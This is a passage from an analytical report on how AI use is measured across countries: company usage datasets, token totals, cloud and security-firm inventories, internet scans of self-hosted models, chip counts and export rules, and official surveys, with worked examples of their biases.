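OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers many more people, since ChatGPT has more than a billion users, but it gives less detail about each country. It was updated on 26 October and covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026. It ranks countries by messages per person without publishing the number of messages. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compares usage rates for Claude but therefore only ranks for ChatGPT.

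Ranks don't show the size of the gaps between countries. Suppose people in the leading country send 10 messages a week each, people in the 60th country send 1, and people in the ten countries ranked just above it send between 1 and 1.1. If the 60th country rises to 1.2 and the leader to 13, while the rest stay the same, the 60th country gains ten places even though it has fallen further behind the leader.

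*From asking to doing* (OpenAI, 2026) claims that the adoption gap between countries is closing. Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica rose the most places in OpenAI's ranking of countries between the first and second quarters of 2026. OpenAI also states that use grew faster in parts of Latin America, Africa and Oceania than elsewhere. That would narrow the gap, but outsiders can't confirm the faster growth from ranks. Anthropic found that the gap was widening for Claude. Both findings could be right, because they cover different periods and the two chatbots have different users.

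The documentation for the first release describes a sample of 100,000 messages a month. If the sample is still that size, a country with 0.05 percent of ChatGPT's use contributes about 150 messages in a quarter. Chance alone gives that count a margin of error of 16 percent, enough to move a country several places in parts of the ranking where countries are close. OpenAI also adds random noise to the counts, a technique called differential privacy, so that nobody can infer much about any single message. The noise can matter for a count of 100 but hardly affects one of 10,000. In February, OpenAI limited its map to countries with at least five million people, but the August comparison covered 144 countries, some presumably much smaller.

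OpenAI also uses different population figures from Anthropic. It divides by a country's whole population, including children, but leaves out messages from accounts whose owners give an age below 18. If adults in two countries each send the same number of messages, but adults are 75 percent of one population and 50 percent of the other, the first country's rate will be one and a half times as high. Signals therefore tends to rank countries with many children too low for how much their adults use ChatGPT.

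OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* lists further exclusions, including deleted conversations and everyone who has refused to let OpenAI train models on their messages. If people in some countries refuse more often, those countries will rank too low. OpenAI infers locations from IP addresses and warns that VPNs and mobile networks can make them wrong. The document doesn't mention a filter like Anthropic's.

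The same page explains why Signals can disagree with *How People Use ChatGPT*, the 2025 study by Chatterji and colleagues on which it builds. The earlier study drew conversations at random and took one message from each, while Signals draws messages directly. If one user has a conversation of 50 messages and ten others have conversations of one message each, the long conversation supplies 9 percent of the messages (1 in 11) under the earlier method and 83 percent (50 in 60) under the new one. A difference between the two publications may therefore reflect the sampling rather than a change in what people do.

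### What the country figures leave out

Either company's product may have users in places that are blank on its map. If someone in China connects through a VPN in Singapore, Anthropic's data will probably omit their use of Claude, while OpenAI's data will probably count them as a ChatGPT user in Singapore.

Business use is a larger omission. Signals covers only the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, and OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in an update for the first quarter of 2026 that Signals understates use at work and in education. It also excludes Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which had about five million weekly users by mid-2026 according to The Next Web (2026). That is far fewer than ChatGPT's billion, but agents generate a lot of text. Among OpenAI's enterprise customers, Codex produced 64 percent of the combined output tokens of Codex and ChatGPT in June, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*.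 A country with many programmers could therefore be one of the heaviest users of OpenAI's models and still have only an average rank in Signals.

Anthropic has studied its API traffic since 2025, and each edition of its report describes the tasks customers use the API for. But Appel and colleagues could give country figures only for Claude.ai. The API already brought in most of Anthropic's revenue in 2024, so these figures probably cover the smaller part of the business.

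Even the API data cover only "1P API" traffic, the June edition's term for requests that customers send directly to Anthropic. Amazon and Google also sell access to Claude through their clouds, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's models. Large companies often buy Claude this way because they already have a contract with the cloud provider, and the index excludes these customers.

Neither company publishes which model versions are used in each country. The closest figure is the share of use served by Opus, Anthropic's class of larger models. In the June edition, that was 54 percent of Claude Code sessions but only 10 percent of chat and Cowork conversations. The March edition gives 51 percent for Claude.ai, but only among paying users. If all Opus use came from paying users and their habits hadn't changed, the 10 and 51 percent figures would imply that paying users had about a fifth of all conversations.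 "Opus" also covers several generations of models, so these percentages would be of very little help in finding where a faulty version was running.

### Company totals

Company-wide totals could show how much of the market the smaller data sets capture. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's API was processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026, up 40 percent in three months. That is about 46 trillion tokens a day.

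| Date | Traffic | Trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | OpenAI's API | 8.6 |
| Late 2025 | Google's API | 14 |
| Week of 1 December 2025 | OpenRouter | 0.8 |
| 5–11 October 2026 | OpenRouter | 25 |
| Late October 2026 | Google's API | 46 |

OpenRouter carried about 6 percent as much traffic as Google's API in late 2025 and more than half as much in October 2026, so it is no longer a negligible part of the market. Some of the increase comes from cheap repeated text. Without the cached DeepSeek tokens estimated earlier, OpenRouter's October figure is about 19 trillion tokens a day, still around 40 percent of Google's. However, Google may count cached tokens differently, or not at all.

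SUFE's figure of 140 trillion tokens a day for China presumably includes the traffic of ByteDance and Alibaba, but SUFE doesn't give separate figures for them. Because that total covers a whole country, while Google's 46 trillion covers only its API and excludes the Gemini app, the two numbers don't show that China uses three times as much AI as Google's customers.

Totals that include a company's own products are even harder to interpret. Suppose a search engine puts an AI summary above the results of two billion searches a day, and the model reads and writes 5,000 tokens for each. That makes 10 trillion tokens a day, more than OpenAI's whole API processed daily in October 2025, although none of the searchers asked for a chatbot. Those tokens belong in an estimate of the load on data centres. Because people read the summaries, they also belong in an estimate of exposure, the number of people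 whom a model's errors could affect. But they are almost no help in estimating how many customers chose the company's models.

O'Shei (2026), in *Google's token volume reflects internal search integration*, argues that Google's 32 billion tokens a minute have this problem because much of the traffic comes from Search and Workspace, Google's office software, but gives no evidence for this. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attributed the tokens to its "first-party model APIs", which could simply mean APIs for Google's own models. If O'Shei is right, OpenRouter is even larger relative to Google's outside customers than the table suggests.

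Developers also use their own models heavily. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's legal team generated 13 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. Staff use is deployment, but it doesn't show customer demand, and a total that includes it will grow whenever the developer automates more of its own work. Totals may also cover different kinds of tokens. The 64 percent figure for Codex counts only output tokens, while OpenRouter also counts prompt tokens, which make up most of an agent's usage.

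Some disclosures can't be used as totals, even though they look like them. In December 2025, OpenAI announced that more than 9,000 organisations had passed 10 billion API tokens and nearly 200 had passed a trillion, according to Tech.eu's *UK and Germany among countries with highest ChatGPT enterprise customers, says OpenAI* (2025). Together, those organisations used at least about 290 trillion tokens. At its October rate, OpenAI's API processed that many tokens in about 34 days, so we can learn little from the announcement without knowing how long the customers took to reach those thresholds. The headline ranks countries by number of customers, and a customer may be a ten-person firm or a bank.

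User totals have fewer of these problems. OpenAI reported more than a billion people using ChatGPT in August 2026, and Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users by October. Many people use both, so we can't add the two. Microsoft estimated from telemetry that 18.8 percent of working-age people used AI services in the second quarter, which is about a billion people. ChatGPT alone has that many users, and Doubao adds more, so Microsoft's estimate looks too low even if some users are outside the age range or have two accounts.

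### Revenue by region

Securities filings are one of the few disclosures that auditors check. American accounting rules require a listed company to separate domestic from foreign revenue and to name any foreign country that accounts for a material share. Alphabet's regional totals are of little help in measuring the use of Google's models, because most of that revenue comes from advertising. Anthropic's 2026 filings are more promising because the company sells little besides access to its models.

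Even a perfect regional breakdown of revenue would show where the money came from, as OpenRouter's billing addresses do, and not where people used Claude. It would also understate use in regions where customers mostly buy the cheaper models. Sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds are also harder to assign to a region, because the cloud company may know the final customer's country when Anthropic doesn't.

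Revenue by region is most useful as a check on usage figures. If a country provided 15 percent of Anthropic's revenue but had 3 percent of Claude.ai conversations, the likely explanation would be heavy business use that the Economic Index doesn't cover.

### Growth without a starting point

Companies choose which figures to release, and they often choose growth rates. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports that companies' ChatGPT messages grew eightfold in a year and that the average organisation's use of reasoning tokens in the API grew 320-fold. A 320-fold increase could mean going from a thousand tokens to 320,000 or from a billion to 320 billion. The German technology site heise criticised the report in an article headlined *OpenAI publishes a vague report on the state of AI in companies*, which adds that the average employee sent 30 percent more messages. The number of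 users must therefore have grown about sixfold, which accounts for most of the growth in messages.

The country figures follow the same pattern. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* shows each region's weekly users as growth since July 2023, which favours regions that started near zero. The Bridge Chronicle's *OpenAI Reports 27x Surge in Codex Users in India* (2026) relays OpenAI's report that weekly Codex users in India had grown 27-fold since January and that India was among the top five countries for Codex, but it doesn't give the number of users.

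A reader can sometimes work out an upper limit from another disclosure. Codex had about five million weekly users worldwide by mid-2026. Even if all of them had been in India, the country would have started the year with no more than 185,000, and the true number was surely much lower. For ChatGPT, OpenAI gave an actual user count. In February 2026, SMEStreet's *OpenAI Signals Report Highlights AI Use Trends In India* reported 100 million weekly users in the country, which is about 7 percent of the population and a number that reflects well on the company.

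A company can give outsiders too favourable a picture of its usage without publishing a false figure. If it has ten possible measures, it can release only the three that went up, and it can stop updating a series when it starts to fall.

In defence of these data, nothing else records the use of closed models directly. Similarweb and Microsoft have to scale up from the devices they can observe, and each step adds assumptions that outsiders can't test. Anthropic and OpenAI start from actual conversations, describe most of what they exclude, and publish data files for others to analyse. When a company's figures and an outside estimate cover the same users, the company's figures are usually better evidence.

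The weakness of these figures is that the company also decides which questions to ask. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that analyses published by the labs often answer the labs' own questions. It describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed studies of Claude's use, Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analyzed it themselves. The same arrangement could produce figures on API use by country and model version without revealing any customer's text. Outside researchers could then help choose what to count, though they would still have to trust Anthropic's data collection.

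## Cloud records, network traffic and scans for self-hosted models

AI models run on hardware that someone has to supply and connect to a network, so cloud companies, network operators and chip sellers hold records that a model's developer may lack. These include traces of open-weight models that companies run themselves. The record holders keep most of this data private. Much of the public data comes from security firms, which have products to sell, and from researchers who count hardware.

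### Cloud platforms and security firms

Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and Google's Vertex let cloud customers call models from many developers. The cloud company runs the model and bills the customer, so it can log the exact model version, the account, the token counts and the region where the machines are. These logs would fill a large gap in Anthropic's country figures, which leave out companies that buy Claude through Amazon or Google.

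They could also cover much of the world's AI use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025. Part of that computing power runs the companies' own products, such as the AI features in Google Search.

None of the three cloud platforms seems to publish how many calls each model receives, let alone break those numbers down by country. If one did, it would have to choose whether to count each call under the customer's billing country or the region where the machines are, and the users might be in neither.

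When a customer rents a bare machine and installs a model on it, the cloud company bills for the hours and may not know what is running. Security firms can see more, because their customers let them inspect accounts and list the software there. The best-known published figures come from Wiz, which sells this service and belongs to Google (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Wiz profits when companies worry about AI they haven't noticed, and Google sells both models and cloud services.

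*State of AI in the Cloud 2026* (2026) draws on hundreds of thousands of cloud environments that Wiz observed in 2025. At least 81 percent used managed AI services, in which someone else runs the model. At least 90 percent had some self-hosted AI software, and at least 63 percent had a self-hosted model. The report applies these percentages to both "organizations" and "cloud environments", although one company can have many environments.

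On its web page for the report, Wiz states that 90 percent run self-hosted "models", but the correct figure for models is 63 percent. The 90 percent figure is for AI software, which can include tools that only call a model hosted elsewhere, so it overstates how common self-hosted models are.

The 63 percent includes organisations that had a self-hosted model only because it came inside software from another firm. These were 18 percent of the organisations with a self-hosted model, or about 11 percent of all the organisations, which leaves 52 percent that had installed a model directly.

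Wiz calls its figures lower bounds because its inventory can miss things, but they are lower bounds only for the environments it inspected. Companies that pay for cloud security are probably larger and more technical than most, so the rate for all companies could well be lower than 63 percent. Wiz warns against reading the figures as a measure of worldwide adoption.

An inventory also shows which models are installed, which may differ greatly from which are in use. According to Wiz's *The State of AI in the Cloud 2025* (2025), about 7 percent of organisations with self-hosted models were using DeepSeek's, a proportion that had more than doubled in January 2025. If 70 of 1,000 such organisations had a DeepSeek model installed, an inventory would give 7 percent even if 65 of them had tried it for an afternoon and forgotten to delete it. DeepSeek released R1 that January, so much of the increase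 probably came from people trying it out.

The 2026 report gives no shares by model or by country, but it does show that 42 percent of organisations depend on a single managed model and 21 percent use ten or more. On OpenRouter, where switching models is very easy, 40 percent of accounts had also used just one. A fault in one widely used model could therefore affect all the managed AI at many companies at once, but Wiz doesn't say which model that would be.

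Wiz's most useful series is the share of its customers using managed AI services. That share was 70 percent in Wiz's first report and 74 percent in the second, which covered more than 150,000 cloud accounts, according to its *Key Takeaways from the 2025 State of AI in the Cloud Report* (2025). It is now 81 percent. The sample also grew, so a few points of the rise could come from new customers.

Companies that rent out chips can measure actual use more directly. Runpod, a cloud platform for AI developers, analysed its own traffic and how busy its chips were, and found that Alibaba's Qwen had overtaken Meta's Llama as the most widely deployed self-hosted language model. BriefGlance's *AI's Reality Check* (2026), which summarises the findings, says they cover 183 countries. Runpod makes money from self-hosting, and its customers are mostly developers without enough hardware of their own. In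 addition, "most widely deployed" may refer to the number of installations rather than the amount of work they do. Still, the result agrees with Hugging Face downloads, where Qwen has a large lead.

### Domain lookups and company gateways

When a phone opens chatgpt.com, it first looks up the server's numerical address through a computer called a resolver. Cloudflare, which sells network and security services, runs a free public resolver called 1.1.1.1 and uses anonymised records of these lookups to rank internet services on its Radar website. In February 2025 it began publishing the rankings daily, including one for generative AI (Cloudflare, 2025). Cloudflare also runs models for paying customers, so it competes with some of the services it ranks.

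In principle, lookups cover more than website panels do, because phone apps and companies' servers also have to find the address of the AI service they call. But a lookup shows only that a device was about to contact a service, not how many questions followed or which model answered them. A company that runs Qwen on its own machines makes no lookup that Cloudflare could link to Qwen.

Devices and local networks also store the resolver's answers for a while. If an office network keeps each address for five minutes and shares it among the staff, it will send the resolver at most 288 lookups a day for chatgpt.com, whether 50 or 500 people use ChatGPT. A server that sends OpenAI a million requests a day might generate no more lookups than that.

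These quirks can produce odd rankings. Cloudflare's *Global expansion in Generative AI* ranked Google's Gemini 16th in March 2025, one place behind Tabnine, a coding assistant. By the end of the year, Cloudflare's *2025 Year in Review* (2025) named Gemini, Claude and Perplexity as ChatGPT's main rivals. Gemini grew in between, but 16th place was hard to believe even in March. Perhaps many people reached Gemini through Google's general addresses, which Cloudflare couldn't attribute to it, while Tabnine's plug-in contacted its servers whenever a programmer was typing.

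A service's rank also depends on how much people use other services. That March, ChatGPT ranked in the mid-50s among all internet services on weekdays and close to 60th at weekends. People may use ChatGPT less at weekends, or they may use it just as much but stream more films.

Radar assigns traffic to countries by internet address, so VPNs cause the same errors as in other location data. A country ranking based on the 1.1.1.1 resolver would also cover only people whose devices use it. People who switched resolvers to get around a block are probably more likely than others in their country to use a blocked chatbot. The ranking could therefore be least reliable in countries that restrict American services, where outsiders have few other sources.

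Employers can see much more about their own staff. Many companies send office internet traffic through a gateway that logs which services each employee contacts. If the gateway decrypts the traffic, it can also record the model named in an API request. The company usually knows which country the employee works in, which is a better guide to location than a billing address. But a gateway misses traffic from personal phones on mobile networks, and an AI feature inside ordinary office software may look like any other use of that software.

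Few of these logs become public. Firms that sell gateways sometimes publish totals, but these cover only companies that were worried enough to buy one, and the sellers benefit if unauthorised use looks common. Many companies also lack good records. In a 2025 survey by Wiz, 87 percent of respondents said they used AI services, and 25 percent couldn't see which ones were running in their environment.

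### Scans for self-hosted models

Ollama, a program for running models locally, normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Some owners make their copy reachable from the internet, on purpose or by mistake. Security researchers scanning the whole internet can count these servers and read the list of models each one offers. No other public method links a particular model to a particular machine without help from the machine's owner, the model's developer or a hosting provider.

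The largest such study is SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, which The Hacker News (2026) reported in January. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, worked with Censys, which sells data from internet scans. Both companies have customers who pay to learn about exposed machines. Over 293 days, they made 7.23 million observations of 175,108 servers in 130 countries.

That total is far larger than the number of servers online at any one time. The researchers saw 36 percent of the hosts only once. A core of about 23,000 hosts, or 13 percent, accounted for 76 percent of the observations.

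The number of machines may be lower still. More than half of the hosts were on fixed-line telecom networks, where a home connection's address can change. If the researchers identified hosts by IP address, as scans usually do, one home computer with a new address every week could count as 42 hosts.

Llama was the most common model family, followed by Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2. The order was the same whether the researchers counted hosts, observations or the days each host was visible. About 40,700 hosts, or 23 percent, had both Llama and Qwen2. A tally of hosts by the model's country of origin would count these hosts twice, once for the United States and once for China.

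DeepSeek may be missing from the top three partly because of how the scan labeled models. "Qwen2" and "Gemma2" look like names of architectures, or basic model designs. If the scan recorded architecture, it would count a computer running one of the DeepSeek models built on Llama or Qwen under the base model's family. A server's list of models can also be wrong because the owner can rename them, and checking which model is running takes separate tests.

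Many of the listed models were probably idle. By late 2025 the average observation found four models on a host, but a group of 5,000 capable hosts that were online 87 percent of the time were running an average of only 1.8 models each. An earlier count, Censys' *Ollama Drama*, found 10,600 exposed hosts, of which about 1,500 answered a test question.

The bigger problem is that exposed servers are a poor sample of self-hosting. A bank that runs Qwen for its staff keeps the server on a private network, and a company with heavy traffic is likely to use a program built for that load, such as vLLM, instead of Ollama. The scan mostly finds servers that belong to hobbyists and small projects or were exposed by mistake. Their models were small, most commonly 8 to 14 billion parameters. Of the recorded precision formats, 72 percent used 4-bit numbers, a heavy compression that lets a model fit on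 modest hardware.

Differences in exposure can distort a model's measured share. Suppose there are 100,000 hobbyists' computers, 60 percent of them with Llama, and 100,000 company servers, 20 percent of them with Llama. Llama's true share is 40 percent. If 5 percent of the hobbyists' computers are exposed but only 0.1 percent of the company servers are, a scan finds 5,000 hobbyists' computers and 100 company servers. Llama's share of the machines found is 59 percent, close to its share among hobbyists.

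The country figures have the same weakness. China had the most hosts, with a little over 30 percent (not the "vast majority", as The Hacker News reports), and the United States came next. China might have more self-hosting, or its networks and cloud companies might do less to block outside connections by default. The figures also show where the servers are, not where their users are. Virginia had 18 percent of the American hosts, probably because it has so many cloud data centres, and Beijing had 30 percent of the Chinese ones.

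SentinelLABS couldn't classify the network behind 16 to 19 percent of the hosts, depending on the method. The scan is good evidence that certain models are present in many countries, outside any company's control. It can't show how much those models are used, or what fraction of self-hosted use it found.

### Counting chips and data centres

A scan can't find a well-protected server, but the server still needs chips, and advanced AI chips appear in sales and customs records. Nearly all of these chips go through packaging, the last stage of manufacture, in Taiwan. Epoch AI uses customs records to track them from there and adds China's domestic production. It estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

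The gap looks smaller when measured by number of chips. China has about 18 percent of them, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report that wrongly describes Epoch as part of the University of Washington. If those chips supply 10 percent of the computing power, the average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

Counting data centres is less informative, because most do ordinary work such as storing files, and one very large site can hold more AI chips than thousands of small ones. Stanford HAI (2026), a university institute that publishes a yearly review of AI, reports 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but Epoch estimates that the United States has acquired only about seven times as much AI computing power as China.

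Smuggling makes China's total uncertain. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI computing power. Its estimates range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the customs figure of 10 percent leaves out these chips, the true share is nearer 15 percent.

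A country's computing capacity limits how much inference its machines can do. If a third of China's computing power was 660,000 H100-equivalents, the total was about 2 million. SUFE's estimate of 140 trillion tokens a day in China comes to 1.6 billion a second. If all of that work ran in China on those chips, and none of them were training models, each H100-equivalent would have to process an average of about 800 tokens a second.

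That rate is demanding but possible, because chips read prompts much faster than they write replies, and agents' prompts are mostly text that the host has already processed. The two estimates are therefore compatible. A rate of 80,000 tokens a second would have meant that either one of the estimates was badly wrong or most of the work ran abroad.

The limit is loose because a chip can generate many more tokens with a small model than with a large one, and the fraction of chips used for training is unknown. Epoch's data on AI chips also leave out most of the laptops and home computers that run small models. And the limit applies to inference within a country, not to use by the people there. Kenya could have almost no AI chips and millions of ChatGPT users, since their requests can go to machines overseas.

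Chips also don't identify the model or the user. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to estimate the size of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. By its estimates, the centre can supply up to 286 megawatts to AI equipment and has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. Cottier and Bye say the centre probably serves many kinds of users and applications. The images can't show whether its machines are running Qwen or DeepSeek, or training a new model.

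Site-by-site research of this kind also covers a minority of the world's working AI capacity. Epoch's list of more than 60 very large sites, built or under construction, represents about 27 percent of it, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three in* (Liang, 2026). Three of the sites are in China.

### When the server and the customer have different nationalities

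Epoch AI assigns chips to countries in two ways. Its customs data and its estimate for May 2025 go by the chips' location. That estimate gave the United States about three quarters of the computing power in large clusters and China 15 percent. Its data on chip owners go by the owner's headquarters, and Epoch AI warns that a company based in one country may build data centres in another. Neither method shows who rents the chips.

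Renting became important enough for the United States to change its export rules. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China already needed an American licence to get advanced chips, wherever they wanted to put them, according to May guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports. But they could rent the same chips from a data centre in another country. The bureau now maintains that some of these rentals were already illegal, which the law firm Morrison Foerster considers open to dispute.

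The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. A seller needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre, "wherever located", that supplies a significant amount of computing power to a company from China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper sees.

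According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure that American export law uses for chips. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. It applies to a single data centre or to several that operate as one. A data centre that takes on a Chinese customer later also needs a licence, and those that already had a Chinese customer when the rule appeared have 90 days to get a licence.

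A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that someone will divert them. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the seller files reports.

Suppose a Singaporean company owns a data centre in Malaysia. It rents 1,000 H100s there to the Brazilian subsidiary of a Chinese company, which uses them to run a chatbot for people in Mexico. Epoch's customs data would place the chips in Malaysia, while a count by owner would place them in Singapore. The customer named in the contract is Brazilian but counts as Chinese under the rule, and the people exposed to the chatbot's mistakes are in Mexico. A database with one "country" column could record only one of these five countries.

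The rule doesn't depend on where the model comes from. A Chinese company that runs Llama in the Malaysian data centre counts towards the threshold, but an American company that runs Qwen there doesn't. Chinese companies' use of computing power can therefore fall without a fall in the world's use of Chinese models, and vice versa.

The rule may eventually produce better records, because data centres must now investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. Those records would link the location of a server to the nationality of the company renting it, which no public data set does on a large scale. They would not identify the model or its users, and the bureau may never publish them.

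They would also miss a lot of use below the threshold. 750 H100s, each processing 800 tokens a second, could handle about 52 billion tokens a day, enough for 1.8 million requests of the average size on OpenRouter. A Chinese company could serve a popular product on that scale from a foreign data centre without triggering the licence requirement for remote access.

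## Surveys of people and firms

To find the share of a population that uses AI, researchers need answers from both users and non-users. They usually survey a probability sample, in which every person or firm has a known chance of selection. Chip records and server scans can't show how many people in a country use AI, and website or telemetry data cover only people whose devices someone can observe.

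A survey of this kind counts someone who uses ChatGPT on a laptop and two phones once. Random selection also lets the researchers state how far chance alone could have moved the result. If a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen people answer yes, the 95 percent margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 1,000 respondents and half of them answering yes, the margin is 3.1 percentage points either way.

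The margin-of-error formula doesn't account for people who refuse to answer. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 American businesses answered a set of AI questions from the US Census Bureau between November 2025 and February 2026, and about 18 percent used AI. For a simple random sample of that size, the margin of error would be only 0.2 points, but roughly 90 percent of the businesses surveyed didn't respond. If 12 percent of the nonrespondents used AI, the true rate was 12.6 percent, and if 25 percent did, it was 24.3 percent. Statisticians can reweight the answers to match the known mix of firm sizes and industries, but that doesn't help if AI users are more likely to answer than similar firms that don't use AI.

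### What the official surveys found

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, first asked individuals about generative AI in 2025. National offices questioned about 330,000 people aged 16 to 74 in person, by phone or online. According to Our World in Data, they asked whether people had used tools such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Midjourney in the last three months to create content such as text, images or code. Across the EU, 32.7 percent had, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus among EU leaders in GenAI use* (2025). Eurostat gives 48 percent for Denmark and 56 percent for Norway, which is outside the EU.

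In the same article, Cyprus (44.2 percent) ranks just above Greece (44.1 percent). The survey averaged about 12,000 respondents per EU country, which gives a margin of error of roughly 0.9 points, so the gap is too small to show which of the two is higher.

In the EU, 15 percent of people had used generative AI for work. Euronews (2026) reports that national figures ranged from 1.3 percent in Hungary to 35.4 percent in Norway. That gap is too large to be due to chance, but Hungary's figure is so low that a problem with the translation or order of the questions seems at least as likely as a real difference.

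Eurostat surveys firms separately and leaves out those with fewer than 10 employees. In 2025, 19.95 percent of EU firms used AI, up from 13.5 percent in 2024, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) reports a figure of 20.2 percent for Irish enterprises in *Artificial Intelligence*. The Irish definition of AI includes text mining and facial recognition. Data mining was the most common use, at 10.8 percent of enterprises, while 9.3 percent used AI to generate language. A large share of the Irish firms counted as using AI may therefore not use a language model.

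The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the most frequent of the official series. Every two weeks, the Bureau sends it to about 200,000 businesses from a sample of 1.2 million with employees. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's tabulation of the results, shows the share using AI rising from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026.

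The European Central Bank polls about 20,000 people in 11 countries. The share of workers using AI doubled from 26 percent in 2024 to 52 percent in 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *AI makes its way into the office* (2026). Eurostat's figure for 2025 is only 15 percent, partly because it is a share of everyone aged 16 to 74, including students and pensioners. If 60 percent of that group have jobs, the figure corresponds to 25 percent of workers. The rest of the gap could come from differences in year or countries, or from Eurostat's narrower question about generative tools.

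### How the wording changes the answer

The period a survey question covers can change the result by more than a year's growth in AI use does. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, reports results from the Real-Time Population Survey, which questions 5,000 to 6,000 Americans each quarter. In November 2025, 40.7 percent of workers answered yes to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", but only 35.2 percent had used it at work in the previous week, and 12 percent had used it daily. The European Central Bank's poll shows a similar pattern, with 44 percent of employed respondents using AI at least weekly and about 18 percent using it daily (Business Quarter, *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%*, 2026). Comparing Europe's weekly figure with America's daily one would wrongly suggest a huge European lead.

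It also matters whose use the question covers. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports that 57 percent of Americans have used AI tools. But the Census Bureau survey behind that figure, from June 2025, asked whether anyone in the household had used AI in the past two months. If each adult in a two-adult home had a 34 percent chance of using AI, and their habits were unrelated, there would be a 57 percent chance that at least one of them used it. Couples' habits are surely related, so the individual rate is probably higher than 34 percent, but we can't calculate it from the household figure.

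The share of firms that report using AI depends heavily on which uses the question covers. Until autumn 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services", wording it chose to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In November 2025 it changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions", and the share answering yes jumped from about 10 percent to 17. A federal shutdown had interrupted the survey for about six weeks, but the old series had been growing by only about 4 points a year, so real growth explains perhaps half a point of the jump and the new wording nearly all the rest.

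The old U.S. question, which asked about AI used in production, made European firms appear more likely than American firms to use AI, although surveys of workers showed the opposite. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes most of this discrepancy to Eurostat's broader question, which asks firms about eight specific technologies used for any purpose. In Europe, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is about five times the share using it in production. Applying that relationship to the 7 percent of American firms that used AI in production in early 2025 gives an estimate of 34 percent for any purpose.

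However, the new American question found only 17 percent. Production use had reached 10 percent by October, which would have predicted 45 percent, more than twice the reported figure. The St. Louis Fed economists suggest that firms remember more uses when shown a list of eight technologies than when asked one general question. That is plausible, and two special Census questionnaires with longer lists did find more use. But the claim that American firms are about level with the Netherlands still depends on an extrapolation that was far too high the only time it was tested directly.

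The Census Bureau changed the question again on 19 October 2026, following an executive order. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the new wording, which refers to "Super Intelligence or SI" and notes that the old name was AI. The examples, which had included machine learning and voice recognition, now include "SI-powered data analysis" and virtual agents for customer service.

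The national figure was 24.6 percent just before the wording changed, and 24.2 and 25.0 percent in the first two results afterward. It had been rising, so it might have been slightly higher without the change. After the change, 13.9 percent of firms didn't know whether they used the technology, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026), compared with 10 to 11 percent in late 2025. Nobody has shown that confusion about the name caused this rise, though it is an obvious explanation.

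Health care businesses seemed to react more strongly, with a fall from 27.6 to 24.6 percent. But EIG, an American think tank, notes that the standard error for a single industry is about 1 to 3 points. A 3-point change between two surveys could easily be chance.

Online polls can overstate national AI use in countries where few people are online, because they leave out everyone who is offline. Suppose a pollster finds that 50 percent of an online panel in Burundi uses AI. Only about 12 percent of Burundians have internet access, so even if the panel represented them accurately, the national rate would be about 6 percent. The panel probably doesn't represent them, because people who join online panels tend to spend more time online than other internet users. A larger panel would reduce the margin of error but wouldn't correct either bias.

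### Why one survey finds 18 percent and another 78

In late 2025, a Census Bureau survey found that 18 percent of American firms used AI, while the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty found 78 percent. The Atlanta survey weights each firm by its number of employees, so its figure estimates the share of workers whose firm uses AI.

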